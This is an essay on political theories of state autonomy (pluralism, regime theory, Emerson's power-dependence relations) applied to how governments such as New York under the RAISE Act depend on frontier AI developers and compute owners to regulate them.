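# State autonomy and dependence on private firms in regulating frontier AI

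## The question, and who controls frontier AI

State autonomy is the ability of public officials to form and pursue aims that differ from those of powerful groups in society. Political scientists disagree about how much autonomy an elected government has when private firms own things it needs in order to act. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a new test case for that disagreement because the companies a state would regulate also hold much of what a regulator would need.

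Suppose a legislature orders every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) to test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The order is lawful and carries fines. But the developers have the models and the computers, and they employ most of the people able to run the tests. Officials who receive a reassuring report may be unable to tell whether the tests were thorough.

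Pluralists hold that political power in a democracy is dispersed among many groups, and that elections and shifting coalitions decide what government does. On this view, passing the law was the hard part, and a government backed by a majority and the courts can expect the developers to comply.

Regime theorists, following Clarence Stone's work on American cities, hold that governing also requires privately held resources, so a legislative vote only partly determines the outcome. They would expect the quality of the tests to depend on how much developers cooperate, and officials to bargain for that cooperation.

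New York State is about to try something similar. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new model, a report that includes the results of their risk assessments. Every three months they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Nearly all of this information comes from the developers themselves. A new centre at Binghamton University will partly address this by evaluating advanced AI systems independently. It has $55 million in donations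 and capital, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly nine hundred times as much, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. The centre needs far less money because an evaluator does not have to train the models it tests, but it still needs developers to give it access to them.

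### What a frontier model is, and why few firms make one

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces in response to any input. Infobae describes them as the files that contain what the AI has learned. Before training, the weights are random and the model is useless. During training, the developer's computers work through enormous quantities of text and other data, predict what comes next, measure the error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Further training follows, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Engineers do not write the resulting abilities in by hand, so even the developer has to test a finished model to find out what it can do.

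Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet therefore also controls who may examine the model closely. Some developers publish their weights instead, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that these models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months in 2026.

Compute means both the chips and data centres that train and run models and the amount of calculation they perform. Lawmakers have used the amount of calculation to define frontier models. California defines one as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York uses the same threshold. A chip performing 10^15 operations a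 second, about the pace of Nvidia's H100, would need some 3,200 years to reach it. A hundred thousand such chips would need about twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre had roughly that capacity in September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The arithmetic goes a long way towards explaining why the field is small. A developer has to pay for the chips, the building and the electricity before it has anything to sell, and the training run costs the same whether the model later finds a thousand customers or a billion. The entry price also keeps moving. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which compounds to a factor of about fourteen by November 2026. A newcomer who raised enough money to match the leaders of two years ago would still be far behind. (A fixed legal threshold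 has the opposite problem: as chips improve, more firms will cross it. Brookings also notes a worry among critics of the California law that companies will stay just under the line.)

### Chips, data centres and models in different hands

There is no agreed count of frontier developers. Epoch AI tracks five of the largest and estimates the compute each was using in December 2025, measured in H100 chip equivalents.

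| Developer | Compute in use, median estimate | 90% range | Main owner of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
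| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The ranges overlap too much to say whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind was ahead. The list is also incomplete, since all five belong to American companies and it leaves out developers in China and elsewhere. Large developers operating in New York must join the state's register by January, which will provide something like an official list.

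The right-hand column matters most for regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users, own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. By contrast, SpaceXAI owns much of its hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists it, under the name xAI, as the only frontier developer in a data set of chip owners that are otherwise cloud companies and Chinese buyers. SpaceXAI also rents hardware to a rival, Anthropic, which now uses Colossus 1.

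Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much of that capacity serves other customers and purposes. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, though their share may grow substantially within a few years.

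Few companies design the chips in the first place. Epoch AI tracks five: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Google is the unusual case, because it holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022 and around three quarters of its holding runs on chips of its own design. The other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

The chips are in a small number of very large buildings. In November 2026 the largest was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which relies on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI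 expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The gap between first and third place is smaller than that, so the order could easily be wrong, though the scale is not in doubt. The sites are also still growing, and Microsoft plans one in Wisconsin of about 2,263 megawatts by 2028.

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta pay for much of this construction. Amazon expects capital investments of about $220 billion in 2026 and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to their October results, reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds $195–205 billion for Google and $135–145 billion for Meta, for a total of $720–740 billion. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Most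 of the money goes to AI. In the first nine months of the year, the four companies and Oracle invested $556.9 billion, more than the $542.9 billion in cash from their operations, according to *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026), so they now pay for part of the building with borrowing, share sales and reserves.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also lead the market for rented computing, with 26%, 19% and 16% of cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Only about a third of that market is specifically for AI, so the shares are a rough guide to who could rent out a training cluster. The division between firms that rent computing and firms that supply it is also shifting. Anthropic and SpaceX entered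 Synergy's top ten providers for the first time that quarter, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

"The AI companies" is too imprecise a term for a rule. A duty to disclose how a model behaves has to apply to the firm that holds the weights, while a duty to report very large training runs could apply to the firm that owns the data center, often a different firm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the California and New York laws place obligations only on model developers, whereas S.B. 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, would also have covered compute providers and auditors.

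### What it means to depend on someone

A firm can own a great deal without anyone needing what it owns. Sociology has had a standard definition of the link between ownership and need since *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) argued that power is a property of a relation between two parties. On this account, calling a firm powerful is meaningless without specifying whom it has power over.

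His definition has two parts. The dependence of A on B is directly proportional to how much A wants the goals that B can help or hinder, and inversely proportional to how available those goals are to A outside the relation with B. The cost of the alternatives counts, so an alternative that exists but is ruinously expensive does little to reduce dependence. Power then follows from dependence:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

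Emerson left the exact function to be settled by observation. The definition shows whether dependence rises or falls when circumstances change, but it does not provide a score.

Suppose a state wants to know whether a new model can help its users make a weapon. If one developer holds the weights and allows no outside tests, the state depends heavily on that developer, because it badly wants the answer and cannot get it anywhere else. If the developer then publishes the weights, the state wants the answer just as much, but a university team with rented chips can look for it. The state's dependence falls to a level set by the cost and difficulty of hiring that team. Dependence would also fall if officials stopped caring about the answer, so low dependence does not imply good regulation.

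Two parties can depend on each other. The large cloud companies other than Google need Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, a figure that Epoch AI uses in its estimates. A state and a developer also depend on each other if the developer wants to sell there. Emerson stressed that equal dependence does not cancel out power. Two parties who badly need each other may each have a lot of power over the other, even though neither has the advantage.

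A state's dependence on private firms also varies with the resource it needs. To test a closed model, a state needs access to the model, chips to run it on, and people who know how to test it. Several companies will rent it chips, but only the developer can grant access to the weights. If the state wanted to find or stop a large training run, the owner of the data centre could help even if the developer would not.

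Size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can do without a firm. Amazon spends the most of the four and has the largest share of the cloud market, yet a developer unhappy with its terms can try other providers. That option helps only if those providers have spare capacity, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand for her company's capacity still exceeded supply. A much smaller company could be harder to replace if it alone held a model that the state needed to examine.

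Emerson listed four changes that make an unequal relation more equal. The weaker party can want less or find other sources. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker one, or lose its own alternatives, typically because the people it deals with band together. A state facing a frontier developer could therefore narrow its rule, build up its own testers, offer something the developer values, or act with other governments so that the developer has fewer alternatives. American states have loosely begun to act together in this way. California's law is already in force, and Illinois will have its own from the start of 2027, with independent audits that New York's does not require.

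## The pluralist premise that legal authority is enough to govern

A state that needs little from anyone does not have the problem Emerson described. Critics of classical pluralism say that pluralists assumed the democratic state was roughly like this. The best-known pluralist work is Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of political power in New Haven, Connecticut, and Nelson Polsby was one of the school's main defenders. *Urban Regimes and the Capacity to Govern* (Stone 1993) lists seven tenets of pluralism, then argues against most of them.

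### From votes to policy

Pluralists start from the premise that Americans genuinely support the basic features of their system, which are democratic government, a mostly private economy and a society without an aristocracy. Radical critics replied that the dominant class had taught everyone else to want these things. Polsby answered that scholars who find "false class consciousness" in other people are imposing their own values on them.

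Elections give the public control over officials. People who agree on the basics still disagree about particular issues, and the majorities that form around those issues are temporary. Politicians have a reason to listen even to small or poor groups, because they might need any group's votes next year. Most people ignore most issues, so influence over each one tends to pass to the few who care about it most.

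Pluralists accepted that some people have far more money and better connections than others, but they thought that the same people did not hold all the advantages. Manley (1983), in *Neo-Pluralism*, sums this up as "noncumulative" inequality, meaning that most people have some source of influence and no single asset, such as money, gives its owner excessive power.

Pluralists took power to be the ability to make people do what they would not otherwise do. They reasoned that because people resist, control takes resources, and it takes more as the controller tries to govern more people, cover more activities or demand more of each person. No group has enough resources to control everything. Pluralists expected modernisation to disperse power further, since a more specialised society has more kinds of groups in it. They also thought that people's preferences came from their place in that society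 and were fairly stable, so they saw politics mainly as adding up preferences.

The pluralist tenet that matters most for regulation is legal sufficiency, the premise that a government's lawful authority is enough to put its decisions into effect. According to Stone, pluralists assume that a government can hand out large benefits and impose large burdens on its own.

One of Dahl's examples relies heavily on the premise that legal authority is enough to govern. He observed that Black residents of New Haven faced severe barriers in social and economic life and voted at high rates. He took this as evidence that they were using their formal political equality to pursue goals that better-off residents preferred to pursue in the private sector. But voting is a good substitute for private opportunities only if the city government can supply something comparable.

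The core of the argument has three premises:

1. Voters decide who holds office.
2. Officials who want to stay in office respond to voters, including small groups of them.
3. The government can carry out what its officials decide.

If all three are true, votes control policy, at least roughly. If the third is false, the other two support only the weaker conclusion that votes control what the government attempts. A majority could then win the election and pass its law without getting the result it voted for.

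American cities provide some evidence that the gap is real. Domhoff writes in *The Shortcomings of Rival Urban Theories* that opponents of urban growth often lose in the end even after electing a majority of officials who share their view. But he blames the power of landowners and developers, so his observation does not show how much of the failure came from weak government and how much from successful lobbying. Votes can also be decisive. Stone himself reports that small property owners in Kalamazoo who were worried about taxes used a referendum to veto the city's redevelopment programme. A veto of this kind is the easiest thing for voters to achieve, since it only requires the city not to act.

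Stone also thinks the pluralist premises conflict. If control takes so many resources that nobody can have much of it, then the government cannot have much either, and it will get little done without voluntary compliance. Influence over such weak officials would not be worth much, so it should not matter so much who controls the government.

A pluralist could reply that people who accept the political system mostly obey its laws voluntarily, so a government can achieve a lot with little coercion. This reply is reasonable for laws that only require people to refrain from something, such as theft or speeding. It is weaker for laws that require skilled work officials cannot easily judge, such as a thorough search for dangerous abilities in a new model.

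### Aims, authority and capacity

Scholars who call a state "autonomous" can mean quite different things. Some, including Skocpol in *Bringing the State Back In*, mean that officials have aims of their own. Eric Nordlinger had argued in 1981 that this is true of democracies too, since elected politicians and civil servants have their own preferences and are imperfect agents of the public.

Such aims need not involve coercion. Skocpol cites Hugh Heclo's history of pensions and unemployment insurance in Britain and Sweden, in which civil servants contributed more to the development of policy than parties or interest groups did. They could do this because they had information and expertise, and they mostly tried to correct what they saw as the failings of earlier policies. By the same reasoning, officials who learn about frontier models mainly from the developers have less basis for an independent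 view, so dependence can affect what they want as well as what they can do.

The claim that legal authority is enough to govern can be true or false regardless of what officials want. If a parliament passed only laws drafted by interest groups, its legal authority would still be enough to govern as long as those laws reliably took effect.

State capacity means the resources a state has for carrying out its decisions. Skocpol lists control of territory, loyal and skilled officials, and plenty of money that the government can move between uses. She notes that states often pursue goals beyond their reach. Skilled officials can be especially hard to recruit, because private firms compete for the same graduates and a country that did not establish prestigious official careers early on finds it difficult to do so later. Capacity also varies by subject. Skocpol quotes Stephen Krasner's remark that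 a state may be able to build an efficient transport network but not to reform its medical system. The general strength of the American government is therefore weak evidence of its ability to regulate AI.

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, drew a similar distinction between despotic and infrastructural power, which has become standard. Despotic power is the range of actions that a ruling elite can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and implement its decisions throughout its territory. A state can have much of one and little of the other, so combining high and low levels of each gives four types of state.

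| Type of state | Despotic power | Infrastructural power | Mann's approximate examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal | Low | Low | Medieval European states |
| Imperial | High | Low | Ancient Egypt, Persia and Rome |
| Bureaucratic | Low | High | Modern capitalist democracies |
| Authoritarian | High | High | Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

Roman emperors were autonomous in that they had aims of their own, and their authority was in principle almost unlimited. They could have a man killed on a whim if he was within reach. But they had little capacity to coordinate what people did across the empire without help from other powerful groups.

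Politicians in modern democracies answer to voters, donors and courts, and cannot simply seize a rival's property. But their governments can tax income at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850, and can enforce their will almost anywhere in their territory within a day.

Peru is a more recent example of a state whose ambitions exceeded its capacity. In 1968, career officers who had studied economic planning as well as warfare took over the state and set out to reform the country from above. They did not have to win an election or bargain with a legislature. Alfred Stepan, whose study Skocpol summarises, found that they reorganised some social groups and economic sectors much more successfully than others, and that some results were contradictory or unintended.

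A single agency can also be much stronger than the government around it, at least for a while. Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold call the US Department of Agriculture after the First World War "an island of state strength in an ocean of weakness". Its experts had administrative experience and ready plans when the New Deal began, so they could design policies of their own rather than simply adopt what farm lobbies demanded. The programmes then strengthened one of those lobbies, the American Farm Bureau Federation, which gained the dominant influence over farm policy after 1936. This is a case of regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered to serve the regulated industry rather than the public, and the same could happen to a capable AI agency.

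### How pluralists can be accused of opposite mistakes

The distinction between aims and capacity helps explain why critics seem to disagree about whether pluralists assume too little state autonomy or too much. Skocpol complained that pluralists saw government mainly as an arena in which interest groups and social movements compete to shape decisions. *Durkheim's Political Sociology* (Hearn 1985) likewise described pluralism as denying the state any independent interests or preferences. Stone, however, wrote that pluralist analysis rests "first and foremost on the assumption of an autonomous state".

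Both can be right because Skocpol and Hearn describe where the government's aims come from, while Stone describes what happens once it has decided. The pluralist state gets its aims from voters and groups and can then carry them out without much help. Mann's bureaucratic state works this way, since groups outside the state control it and its own machinery enforces what they decide.

Mann thus gives the pluralists some support, since he thinks modern democracies roughly fit this type. But he adds that they are strong towards individuals and weaker groups, and feeble towards dominant ones. He also points out that the techniques behind infrastructural power, such as literacy, coinage and fast communication, belong to society as a whole, so private groups can use them too. In frontier AI, the relevant infrastructure is mostly private. A government that relies on developers to test their own models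 and report the results is, in this one area, a little like Mann's feudal state, which governed largely through infrastructure that independent nobles, clerics and towns supplied by contract.

Part of the dispute was about what pluralists had actually written. Almond (1988), in *The Return to the State*, reviewed the older literature and rejected the charge that it had reduced the state to society, though he granted that political scientists had neglected administrative history. Three critics, Nordlinger, Lowi and Fabbrini (1988), replied in the same journal under the same title. Skocpol's own account leaves room for Almond's defence. She acknowledges that pluralist case studies often found leaders, such as Mayor Richard Lee of New Haven, going well beyond what voters or groups had demanded. She objects that pluralist theory did not account well for such findings.

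More basically, it may be hard to say where the state ends. *The Limits of the State* (Mitchell, 1991) argues that the line between state and society runs inside a single network of institutions, even though it looks like a border between two separate things. For example, an engineer at an AI developer who runs a legally required safety test and sends the result to a public agency is a private employee doing part of the government's work. Asking how autonomous the state is from her employer makes sense only after deciding whether the test counts as part of the state.

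### Whether Stone is fair to Dahl

Stone has some evidence for attributing to Dahl the view that legal authority is enough to govern. He quotes Dahl's description of government as "the single most effective institution for coercion". He also notes that Dahl framed inequality as a problem of unequal resources helping some people to influence voters and officials. In that account, money matters because it can change what officials decide. Dahl says much less about the possibility that officials will need the cooperation of people with money to carry out their decisions.

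The quotation is weaker evidence than Stone needs, however, because a government can be better at coercion than any other institution and still be unable to achieve much by coercing people. Stone is also tentative about why Dahl would have made the assumption, suggesting that it is "perhaps" because scholars usually define the state by its monopoly of legitimate violence.

Dahl's account of New Haven is another problem for Stone's reading. Dahl attributed Mayor Lee's success in redeveloping the city to Lee's skill at rousing latent support and negotiating among the people who stood to gain or lose. Stone himself says that the coalition Dahl described has all the marks of what he would call a regime. Dahl evidently saw that governing takes more than giving orders, but he treated the rest mainly as a matter of political skill and winning consent.

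It is probably fairest to say that Dahl's theory requires legal authority to be enough to govern, and that he never defended this as a general claim. Stone also makes a more modest argument that doesn't depend on any reading of Dahl. He accepts that national governments have more authority than cities, and that European governments seem to have more than American ones, but argues that even a strong national state needs private cooperation to rearrange activities that private actors carry out.

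### The later revision and Manley's objection

Dahl later moved away from the early theory. In 1976 he and Charles Lindblom added a long introduction to *Politics, Economics and Welfare*, first published in 1953. By then the Vietnam War, Watergate, inflation and persistent inequality had made American government look much less successful. They wrote that the role of business in politics is different in kind from that of any interest group, and more powerful, and that interpretations of American politics as a competition among interest groups were "seriously in error" for ignoring this. They called for major structural reforms and a redistribution of wealth and income.

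In Manley's summary of their new position, many important public decisions are left to the market, and government has to induce businesses to perform their functions because it cannot simply command them. Lindblom developed the idea in *Politics and Markets* (1977), which concludes that the large private corporation does not fit into democratic theory. If governments have to induce firms, then winning control of a government is not enough to determine what those firms do. Two leading pluralists had in effect given up the idea that the state is self-sufficient, at least in economic policy.

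Manley argued that Dahl and Lindblom's revision left their theory inconsistent. Pluralism seems to need a rough balance among groups, since a system that one group dominates better fits a theory of elite or class rule. Dahl and Lindblom now said that business held a privileged position, but they still treated the existence of many independent groups as the foundation of democracy. They wanted major reforms but insisted that change should come in small steps, through institutions they considered defective. They also blamed the public for its "irrational" attachment to private ownership. Manley thought this came close to blaming the victim, since neither major party had ever offered voters an alternative.

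Dahl partly answered this in *Dilemmas of Pluralist Democracy* (1982), where he called it absurd to suppose that pluralists had ever thought all interests equally able to defend themselves. That is true, but it does not establish how unequal groups can become before pluralism stops being an accurate description. Manley was right to ask for such a limit, though he did not supply one. He preferred a Marxist class analysis, in which the state exists largely to protect private property, but the inconsistency he found is real whether or not that analysis is correct.

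This problem also differs from Stone's. Manley worries that business has too much influence over government decisions. If a reform left frontier developers with no more influence over the legislature than any other group of citizens, the legislature might pass stricter laws, but officials would still need the developers' models and staff to find out whether those laws were working.

### An order to withdraw a model

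A simple hypothetical case can test the premise. A national government orders a developer headquartered in its country to stop offering one named model, and the courts uphold the order. The developer has kept the weights private and sells access over the internet.

This case favours the premise that legal authority is enough. The developer can end public access by switching off the service, which takes no difficult or creative work. Its offices, bank accounts and executives are within reach of the courts. The government would need a serious penalty, since New York's maximum fine of $3 million equals about half an hour of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2026, but a legislature can raise the maximum.

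Basic monitoring would also take little effort, because any customer can see whether the service still works. Stone says that coercion succeeds most readily when an active constituency supports it and watches for violations. The government might not have to build that constituency here, since rival developers would gain the withdrawn model's customers and would be glad to report any cheating. In this case, private cooperation helps the government without giving the regulated firm much leverage.

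The order becomes harder to enforce if the developer looks for ways around it. The developer could fine-tune the model slightly and sell the result under a new name. Outsiders could compare the two models' answers, but similar answers would be weak evidence, because separately trained models may also behave alike. Inspectors would learn more from the weights and training records, which the developer holds. The government can order the developer to hand them over, but would then need people who can interpret them. A cloud company that resells the model would also have to stop. An order against offering a model does not stop the developer from using it internally, where no customer would notice.

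Officials also need a reason to issue the order. A public disaster caused by the model would give them one, but if only careful testing would reveal the danger, they depend on the developer for access to the model and may never learn that they have grounds to use their authority.

Customers, including businesses and perhaps government offices, may have built the model into their daily work. Many could switch to a rival's product, but some would face weeks of disruption and would ask for a delay. It then matters whether officials have aims of their own and enough independence to hold to them under pressure. A government might give in even if it has plenty of capacity to enforce the order. A pluralist could fairly describe that outcome as democracy at work, with a minority that cares intensely getting its way on an issue that most people ignore.

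The case is different if the developer has already published the weights. The government can make the developer remove the files from its website, and the developer may comply within the hour, but copies will remain in use on other computers, some of them abroad.

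## Regime theory and the resources a governing coalition needs

Governments often want private firms to do things that are hard to command, such as invest in a poor district or search a product carefully for flaws. An order to switch off a service is easier for a developer to obey because it calls for one simple act. Regime theory is an account of how governments get firms to do the harder things, and why these efforts often fail.

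According to Smith's *Urban Regime Theory*, Stone defined an urban regime as the informal arrangements through which public bodies and private interests work together so that they can make and carry out governing decisions. The word "regime" has other meanings in political science. Scholars of international relations use it for the principles and rules that guide how states behave on a subject such as trade, and a "regulatory regime" is the set of laws, agencies and procedures that govern an industry. New York's RAISE Act will create a regulatory regime when it takes effect, but a regime in Stone's sense would exist only if officials and private actors kept working together for years.

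Stone did take one idea from the international theory, Stephen Krasner's view that regimes come between basic causes and outcomes and have some effect of their own. Stone thought this was true of city regimes too. Two cities might lose the same kind of factory and respond quite differently because different coalitions run them.

### From private ownership to governing coalitions

Stone takes a "liberal political economy" as given, meaning that voters choose important officials in open and competitive elections and private investors make most of the decisions that guide the economy. Stephen Elkin, whose *City and Regime in the American Republic* (1987) was another early work of regime theory, saw this as a division of labour between officials and investors. A regime is the set of arrangements that connects the two sides.

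Under this division of labour, private actors run many of the activities that a community relies on. Firms decide where to build and whom to hire, banks decide who gets a loan, and universities and charities provide services. Winning an election does not give officials control over these activities.

Officials can mostly leave private actors alone if they are content with how those actors behave, but changing that behavior may take money, skill and effort. Coercion can help, but Stone thinks it seldom works alone. Officials who want change therefore look for partners who control the resources their plans require.

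A coalition can govern only if its members' combined resources match its agenda. Members who joined to achieve something will drift away if the coalition cannot deliver it. Stone explains a city's policies by who belongs to the governing coalition, how its members relate to one another, and what resources each contributes.

This would explain why the coalition that wins an election is often not the one that governs. Stone quotes the political scientist Stein Rokkan: "Votes count but resources decide." A mayor might win with the votes of poor neighbourhoods and then govern with the downtown banks, because the mayor needs loans and investment for the next four years.

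The argument does not show that officials always need business. For example, New York City's long-running progressive housing policy relied partly on money from labour unions. The argument also does not apply equally to every policy, because Stone is mainly concerned with new practices and relationships. A government that only wants to keep its existing services going needs much less help.

### Power to get things done

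Pluralists see power as overcoming resistance. Stone calls this the social control model, or "power over". He proposes a social production model, in which power is the capacity to get things done by combining resources, or "power to".

Hochschild (2008), in *Clarence N. Stone and the Study of Urban Politics*, gives the example of a mayor who wants better schools. Voters elect the school board separately, and it has its own budget. The teachers' union is mainly concerned with protecting its members, judges oversee spending on special education, and middle-class families are moving to the suburbs. The mayor can achieve very little, even though nobody is dominating the mayor. Hochschild adds that Stone and his colleagues, in a study of school reform in 11 American cities, found that progress was possible when the people involved worked toward the same goal.

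A governing coalition's "power to" act can turn into "power over" groups outside it. The coalition produces jobs, contracts, parks and new schools, and it can decide who gets them. Groups that stay outside miss out, so they have a reason to join on the coalition's terms. In Emerson's language, outsiders depend on the coalition for benefits they cannot get elsewhere, which gives it power over them even if no member threatens anyone.

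This also helps explain why such coalitions last. In Stone's account, the amount of benefit depends on cooperation, which takes time to build, so partners who have learned to work together are reluctant to start again with strangers. If politics were only about dividing a fixed set of benefits, a losing group could always tempt a few winners away with a better offer.

Stone's most original claim is probably that feasibility shapes what officials want. People usually prefer a cause that might succeed to one that looks hopeless. Their support makes the cause more likely to succeed, which attracts more support. Money is especially useful for starting this process because it suits almost any project, brings quick results and requires little trust between the people exchanging it. Stone suggests that business may prevail in capitalist societies largely because it is easy to organise people around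 profitable activities, whether or not everyone accepts business's ideas.

If this is right, officials can come to share the aims of business without anyone bribing or persuading them. An official who believes that only developers will ever be able to test their models might sincerely prefer a law based on self-reporting. Researchers would not see this in a record of who won each dispute over the bill, because the official would never have proposed anything else.

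The same feature makes the theory hard to test. An official who never proposes independent testing may think it is impossible, or may not care about it. To tell the difference, a researcher needs evidence of what officials considered and dropped.

### New Haven in two readings

Dahl and Stone largely agree about what happened in New Haven. Mayor Richard Lee rebuilt much of the city's centre, and the work displaced about a fifth of the population. Dahl called change of this speed and scale "a minor revolution".

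In Dahl's account, Lee's political skill turned a vague wish for revival into active support. Downtown property owners gained more than most, but the policy also benefited citizens in general. Lee still had to win elections, and groups could use their votes to pursue other issues. The city could therefore change quickly while influence remained dispersed.

Stone replies that a vague wish for revival cannot explain how the programme survived despite so much disruption, delay and opposition. Raymond Wolfinger, who also studied New Haven, had credited one of the main projects to four advantages: technical skill, a talent for public relations, Lee's control of his government and party, and Lee's alliance with businessmen and Yale University. Stone emphasises the alliance and the money the federal government offered for urban renewal.

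Redevelopment gave Lee a highly visible achievement, professional planners a chance to make their mark, the party jobs and contracts to hand out, and business and Yale better surroundings. Only a few organisations had to agree, and they controlled most of what the work required, so they could proceed despite strong opposition. The federal government offered Lee no similar inducement to form a different coalition. Stone thinks city hall wanted redevelopment partly because it was achievable.

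These accounts overlap more than Stone's contrast suggests. Two of Wolfinger's four advantages, technical skill and public relations, fit Dahl's story at least as well as Stone's. Popular feeling, a gifted mayor and rich allies may all have been necessary.

Several kinds of evidence could help to decide between them:

- **Timing.** If Lee was committed to large-scale redevelopment before he knew about the federal money or had business support, feasibility did not create his preference.
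- **Other cities.** Dahl's account implies that an equally skilful mayor with similar voters could often succeed without business by finding other supporters. Stone would expect most such mayors to fail or to choose a smaller goal.
- **Other programmes.** If Washington had offered equally generous grants for schools, and New Haven had pursued them just as vigorously, the money would matter more than the alliance with business.
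- **Opposition.** If Lee changed his plans when displaced residents threatened to vote against him, elections constrained him in the way that Dahl believed.

Who started the programme also remains an open question. Domhoff, who re-examined New Haven in a 1978 book, complains that later pluralists repeated Dahl's claim about Lee's initiative as if nobody had challenged it. But evidence that businessmen had the idea first would support a theory of business dominance more than it would support Stone's claim about feasibility.

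### Atlanta from 1946 to 1988

Stone developed the theory in *Regime Politics* (1989), a history of Atlanta after the Second World War. The sociologist Floyd Hunter had already made the city famous among political scientists by arguing that a few businessmen ran it. *Clarence N. Stone* (Pierre, 1991), a review of the book, describes the city's population as about equally Black and white, with white people dominating politics and finance.

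Federal courts helped create Atlanta's governing coalition by striking down the white primary, which had kept Black voters out of the elections that mattered in the South. White business leaders had money but few votes, so they formed an alliance with the Black middle class, which now had votes but little money. The alliance aimed to redevelop the city and gradually reduce segregation, with the slogan "the city too busy to hate".

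In *Now and Then*, a later essay on Atlanta, Stone (2015) argues that the city's corporate leaders were willing to negotiate partly because they cared about opinion elsewhere. Robert Woodruff, who ran Coca-Cola, worried about how Atlanta would look to the rest of the world. Georgia's rural politicians had no such worry, and they thought their way of life was at stake. The alliance lasted through a large annexation, the desegregation of schools and public transport, and a shift to a Black majority.

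Maynard Jackson became the city's first Black mayor in 1973. He encouraged neighbourhoods to take part in city planning and tried to use his office against the downtown business elite. As Pierre summarises the book, this made him more popular with voters but alienated business and potential investors. It led to stalemate and friction more than better living conditions for the poor Black residents who had helped elect him. Stone blamed tacit opposition from business and the white middle class.

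The next mayor, Andrew Young, repaired the relationship. He relied heavily on development agencies insulated from political pressure, and described his job as seeing that "whites get some of the power and blacks get some of the money". Stone counted the period as a single regime because its central members and their way of cooperating stayed the same, although the Black partners became much more influential.

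Poor Black residents gained little from it. City policy left many problems of race and poverty unaddressed, and the benefits of growth did not trickle down as its supporters had promised. Some excluded groups had as many votes as the insiders, but they were poorly organised and had little else to offer a partner.

Jackson's experience is good evidence for Stone because Jackson had a popular mandate and the full legal authority of his office, but lacked other resources and could not carry out much of his agenda. But it is one case, and Jackson took office during a national recession, which would have discouraged investors under any mayor. Pierre also doubts that Stone defined the governing coalition clearly enough. If the coalition includes everyone with a say in policy, the claim that it governs is true by definition.

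### Four kinds of regime

In his 1993 article, Stone sorted American city regimes by how difficult their agendas are. He did not design the categories to compare countries, and he warned that they simplify even American cities.

| Regime | Agenda | Governing task | Resources needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Routine services, usually with low taxes | Delivering routine services | Little beyond occasional approval from voters |
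| Development | New land use, to promote growth or slow decline | Coordinating the leaders of major institutions | Legal power to take land, private investment, subsidies, expertise and business contacts |
| Middle-class progressive | Environmental protection, historic preservation, affordable housing | Complex regulation | The resources of a development regime, plus organisations that can inform and involve citizens |
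| Lower-class opportunity expansion | Better education and job training, wider ownership of homes and businesses | Mass mobilisation | The resources of a progressive regime, plus mass participation and probably outside funding |

Maintenance is the easiest task, but it offers ambitious politicians few rewards, and it may mean accepting a city's decline. Development is harder, though few people must cooperate. The rest of the public only has to refrain from voting the mayor out, but even that is not certain. Mayor Kevin White of Boston became unpopular partly because of his development policies.

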